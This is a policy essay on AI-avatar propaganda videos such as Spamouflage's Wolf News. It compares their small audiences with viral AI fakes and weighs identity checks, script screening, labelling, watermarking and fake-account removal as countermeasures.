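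The two billion total counts views, not people, and not all of those views went to AI news anchors. Only five of the 26 channels had AI-generated anchors at a news desk, while most of the network's videos used a synthetic voice without an anchor. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views. The figures also cover each channel's whole lifetime, and the oldest account dates from 2007. The researchers suspected that someone had turned older channels into AI content farms in 2025, so some of the views may belong to earlier, unrelated videos. Individual videos did reach millions, however.

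Shadow Play, one of the operations in *Cheap Tricks*, posted pro-China video essays with AI voice-overs on channels that had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still counted it as a failure because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. That is reason to suspect that some of the views were fake too, though many people watch YouTube without commenting. If even a tenth of the views were real, Shadow Play reached far more people than Wolf News.

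In the most striking success, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video to TikTok on 9 December 2025, and soon afterwards to Facebook, in which four AI-generated French journalists reported a coup in France. It had more than 12 million views, at least 8,000 times the highest estimate for Wolf News. *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* (Abo Marq, 2025) reported that one of the journalists claimed to work for an invented outlet called "Live 24". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said a worried African head of state had written to ask him what was going on, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. That is only one anecdote, but it is more evidence of an effect on a real viewer than anyone has found for Wolf News.

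The boy told AFP that he mainly wanted to make money and had earned seven euros from the video, according to *The Burkinabe high school student who angered Macron with his AI video*. He used it to advertise lessons in making AI videos, at ten euros an hour. He said he also wanted to frighten people and answer what he saw as French lies about the Sahel. He did not belong to the group of online activists who spread propaganda for Burkina Faso's military government.

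Two differences help to explain these audiences. The video that claimed there was a coup in Paris looked like urgent news, which people pass on to friends, while a presenter complaining about American gun violence told viewers nothing they couldn't hear elsewhere. The coup video also spread because real users shared it, whereas Wolf News depended on fake accounts.

People who want money from views have a reason to drop whatever nobody watches. The boy in Burkina Faso began with motivational videos and switched to fake news when they attracted little interest. The YouTube channels moved from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and then Iran, and DFRLab thought their owners were testing which conflicts drew the most viewers. The researchers saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the owners received any of the revenue. If the American charges are accurate, Spamouflage's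 operators answered to police headquarters, so they could produce videos for years without finding an audience.

Political operations can still reach a large public. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, followed Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that uses AI to create and spread false stories. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports 55.8 million views for five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025, up from 845,000 views for the one such story it found in the previous four months. The number of posts spreading the stories rose about 41-fold, from 938 to 38,877, while the average views per post rose only from about 900 to 1,400. Most of the growth therefore came from the number of posts, so high-volume propaganda can reach many people even when the typical post gets few views.

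The closest recent counterpart to Wolf News uses stolen faces instead of stock avatars. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to push divisive videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The operators were almost certainly outside North America. They gave the influencers AI voices and altered their lips to match scripts that were often written by AI. Between August and November 2026 they posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 each. A familiar face and the style of an ordinary influencer may suit TikTok better than an unknown anchor with a wolf logo, but it is impossible to tell from the view counts alone how much was due to the faces rather than the subject or the platforms.

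*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business that hires real people instead of AI presenters to read AI-written scripts about American politics on YouTube. One of them, a middle-aged man called "William" who speaks from his kitchen table, has had more than 14 million views.

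## Which rules could have stopped videos like these?

A rule could have stopped the Wolf News videos when the customer opened an account, when the script reached Synthesia, when the software produced the file, or when fake accounts posted it. Synthesia's existing ban on political scripts for stock avatars was the rule most likely to have worked. Governments have since brought in laws on identity checks and labelling, but none applied in November 2022. Most would have made the videos easier to label or trace but would not have kept them offline.

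### Checks on customers

A company that verifies its customers asks for identification issued by a third party, such as an identity card or a business registration number, and refuses anyone who can't provide it. This deters people who don't want to be named and leaves a record for investigators.

China has made such checks compulsory. On 25 November 2022, the same week that accounts were posting the Wolf News videos, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, providers must verify users' real identities, for instance against a mobile number or identity card. They must also review what users type and what the software produces, and report illegal content to the authorities.

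These rules, which an AFP article in Hong Kong Free Press mentioned alongside Graphika's findings, would probably not have bound Synthesia. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, they cover services provided "within the territory" of China, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) summarizes them with the same limit. The translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the words about territory, which makes the rules look worldwide, but the Chinese original contains them. A London company selling subscriptions over the web is not obviously providing a service inside China, even if one of its customers is in Beijing.

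China Justice Observer lists the Ministry of Public Security as one of the three bodies that issued the rules, and U.S. prosecutors accuse officers of that ministry of running fake accounts as part of their job. If the accusation is true, the ministry would have been helping to enforce the rules against its own officers. The rules also did not visibly hinder Spamouflage afterwards. Within a year it was using anchors made with CapCut, a Chinese company's tool, though it is unclear whether the rules covered the version the operators used.

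The EU does not require avatar makers to know who their customers are. Article 50 of its AI Act, which deals with synthetic media, contains no such requirement.

A simple identity check might not have stopped the Wolf News customers. Spamouflage had often taken over other people's accounts, and an operator who can obtain an old YouTube channel can probably obtain a verified phone number. Proof of a registered business would have been harder to fake, although a front company could have supplied it. Customer records also help outsiders only if the company has to hand them over. Synthesia knew enough about the customers to suspend them but declined to share that information.

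### Screening by the toolmaker

Synthesia checks each script before generating the video, as The Next Web (2026) described, so if it blocks a script, there is no video to track down online later.

Partnership on AI published the main voluntary standard, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, on 27 February 2023, twenty days after Graphika's report. It recommends that toolmakers explain the risks of their products, build in ways to disclose that content is synthetic, and publish restrictions on use that they "seek to enforce". Organisations that join must contribute a case study each year, but the Partnership does not audit or certify them.

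Synthesia supports the framework, but following it would not have stopped Wolf News. The framework's practices for toolmakers do not include checking a script before producing the video. Synthesia had already published restrictions on use in 2022 but did not enforce them reliably, and the Partnership does not inspect enforcement.

A year later, Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), an analysis of eleven case studies, recommended screening. Its first best practice is that toolmakers should moderate content instead of leaving it all to social media platforms, with Synthesia as the leading example. The Partnership was therefore partly recommending the practice that had failed in the Wolf News case, although Synthesia had tightened its screening by then.

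The same analysis reports that critics of moderation by toolmakers say it stifles expression and gives a few companies too much power over what people can make, while supporters say harm is harder to prevent once the material exists. The Partnership sides with the supporters because an early check adds to the platforms' own. It also wants companies to document how they decide borderline cases, but the borderline examples it takes from Synthesia are misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. Those videos contain claims that a moderator can look up, unlike a plea for cooperation between China and the United States.

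A flat ban on political content avoids that difficulty. Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, has argued that strict bans limit legitimate speech but may suit a company that cannot judge political content.

The ban would also have blocked legitimate speech, since a charity campaigning against gun violence could have submitted nearly the same script as the Wolf News operators. Synthesia's later exception for enterprise customers would not help a small campaign group that could not afford an enterprise plan.

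But Gregory's concession is persuasive for stock avatars in particular, because a moderator's mistake harms the actor. The charity loses a convenient presenter, but it can still film one of its own staff.

A vendor's decision to keep its avatars out of politics is easier to defend than a law imposing the same ban on every company, because under the law the charity could not turn to another tool. WITNESS raised a similar concern about a proposed Indian rule for online platforms, warning that over-broad takedowns could stifle satire and journalism as well as deception.

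British law does not appear to require an avatar maker to screen scripts or check customers. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search engines and services where users encounter material from other users. A tool that returns a finished video to its customer is neither, though a feature for sharing videos publicly could bring part of a service under the Act. Even then, the Act's central duties concern illegal content, and neither Wolf News script was obviously illegal. Synthesia told Ofcom in 2022 that its terms of service went further than the law required. This was true, so no regulator had grounds to step in when the company failed to enforce them.

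### Labels, watermarks and provenance data

A visible label is a notice to viewers that AI made the video. A watermark here means a pattern hidden in the picture or sound that software can detect. Provenance data is a record, attached to the file, of how it was made, and the C2PA standard adds a cryptographic signature so that later tampering can be detected. Watermarks and provenance data mainly help platforms, which can read them and then add their own visible label.

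China and the EU both require AI-generated content to be marked, though their rules differ somewhat. The Chinese entries in this table come from AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

| | China's labelling measures | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to add hidden marks |
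| Hidden mark | Data in the file giving the provider's name or code and a reference number | A machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content |
| Visible label | The provider adds it, unless the user asks for a copy without one | Professional users must label the deepfakes they make |
| Duty on platforms | Check uploaded files and label AI content, including suspected cases | None in Article 50 itself |

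The relevant rules for Synthesia are the EU's, because the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU. A company that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, noted that content published before August 2026 needs no label, so surviving copies of the Wolf News videos can stay as they are.

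*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) introduced a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the binding duties behind it. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Synthesia, which signed the section for companies that provide AI systems.

If someone made the Wolf News videos today, Synthesia would have to put a hidden mark in them. Whether the operators would also have to add a visible label depends on the definition of a deepfake. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) summarises deepfakes as images, video or audio that someone has generated or edited with AI. The Act itself also requires a resemblance to "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". Anna and Jason resemble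 the actors who sat for them, so they probably count as deepfakes. A news anchor with a wholly invented face is a more doubtful case.

The operators would probably have ignored the duty to disclose that their newsreaders were artificial, since they were already hiding behind fake accounts. A European regulator would also have struggled to fine people it could not identify.

The hidden mark does not depend on the operators' honesty, but it has to survive their editing. The Wolf News videos mixed the anchors with stock images and news footage. Editing software may drop the data attached to the original clip when it exports a new video, and a screen recording does not capture that data. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture, but cropping, compression or deliberate interference can damage it. In 2023, Partnership on AI called durable marking an open research problem.

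China has tried to close some of these gaps. It bans maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so. Even when a file has no hidden mark, platforms must look for signs of AI and label videos in which they find them as suspected AI content. But under the same measures, as AGORA reproduces them, a user can ask for a copy without a visible label if the provider keeps a log for at least six months. Draft rules on "digital humans" would require a prominent label throughout an avatar's appearance, China Daily reported in April 2026. That label would be harder to cut out than one on the opening screen. The consultation on the draft closed in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026).

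The Chinese measures would have done little to stop the Wolf News videos even if they had existed in 2022. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, where the videos appeared, do not operate in mainland China, so they would have had no duty to check for the labels China requires. The draft measures on digital humans also apply only to services offered to the public within China.

A label that stayed on the videos would have told viewers that Alex was artificial, but not that a pro-China network had put him there. An expert at the think tank Interface told Tech Policy Press that a label does not show whether content is misleading, and that a message can persuade people who know AI produced it. The labelled YouTube "experts" that Graphika studied in 2026 are consistent with this, since viewers still subscribed and sent them questions. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz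 and Cardona, 2025) recommends that platforms weigh several signals of trustworthiness instead of relying on AI labels alone.

Hidden marks may be more useful to investigators than to viewers. A reference number like the one China requires would let a provider match a video to an order without recognising the presenter's face. That would have added little in 2022, when the faces were in a public catalogue, but it would help with the 2026 videos whose presenters' faces have not been traced.

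### Removing the fake accounts

Platforms can act without deciding whether a video is synthetic or its script is true. Meta, for example, prohibits what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which people use networks of fake accounts to mislead others about who they are. It removed Spamouflage accounts in 2023 based on evidence of such coordination.

A rule against misrepresenting who is speaking fits Wolf News better than any rule about AI, because the speaker's identity was the false part. It would have covered the videos even if the operators had hired a human newsreader, while still allowing a charity to post a similar script under its own name.

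The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people manipulate their services through fake or automated accounts. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with the offence of foreign interference. That offence can cover true information from someone who lies about who they are, which sounds much like Wolf News. But it also requires a link to a foreign power and an intended or likely effect of a specified kind, such as interference in British politics, so two videos aimed largely at Americans would be a poor fit. The United States has no comparable duty for platforms, so the companies largely decide how to handle such videos.

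The US government has also withdrawn much of its support for this work. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared leads with platforms, and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign information campaigns. It also announced deep cuts to the intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence. Officials argued that this work had led to Americans being censored. Much of the public evidence about campaigns in 2026 comes from private firms and think tanks, which can't see the login records or internet addresses that platforms hold.

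Faster removal would have taken the Wolf News videos down sooner, but hardly anyone was watching them. It would not have shut down the network either, since Spamouflage was still posting on YouTube that November despite Google's mass removals. Repeated removals probably kept the network's accounts too new and obscure to build a following, which may be one reason so few people saw Alex. Removals have a better claim than any other measure to have limited the damage, but the content was so dull that it is hard to know how much credit the platforms deserve.

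Rules against networks of fake accounts don't cover a real person who posts a false story. The teenager in Burkina Faso who made up a coup in France reached millions without such a network. Platforms need a different rule for these cases, and to apply it they have to judge the content.

### Would the operators have gone elsewhere?

The main objection to controls on a company like Synthesia is that propagandists will use a less careful competitor, or a model they can download and run themselves. Downloadable models are harder to regulate because no company sees the script or knows the user, and someone with the model's code can often switch off the step that adds a watermark. Article 50 also applies to open-source systems, but it restrains the people who release them more effectively than the people who alter them.

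The objection is more than theoretical, because Spamouflage easily replaced Synthesia with CapCut. Nobody outside the network knows whether Synthesia's tighter rules caused the switch. The operators may have preferred a cheaper or more familiar tool.

Partnership on AI accepts that bad actors will ignore its guidance, but argues that the industry should still act. One version of this argument is that controls make propaganda harder to produce. Losing a cheap account hardly matters to a state-backed network, but having to register a company for each new account, wait for approval and risk exposing a real name would be a more serious nuisance. The network could avoid these obstacles, however, by switching to a competitor that asks only for an email address.

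Accounts with a commercial vendor also leave a trail, as they did in the Wolf News case. But keeping propagandists out works against this benefit. As mainstream companies become stricter, operators have more reason to choose tools that leave no records, which makes their next presenter harder to trace. A vendor that quietly kept evidence and passed it to investigators might be more useful against a network like Spamouflage than one that refused the order, but it would have to let through some propaganda that uses an actor's face.

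The displacement objection is also weaker against some rules than others. An operator can replace an avatar tool in an afternoon, but can't so easily replace Facebook or YouTube, because the audience is there. The objection also has little force against rules meant to protect the actors. If Synthesia had rejected the Wolf News scripts, the man and woman whose faces the operators used would have been better off, even if the operators had found another presenter and the public had not benefited.
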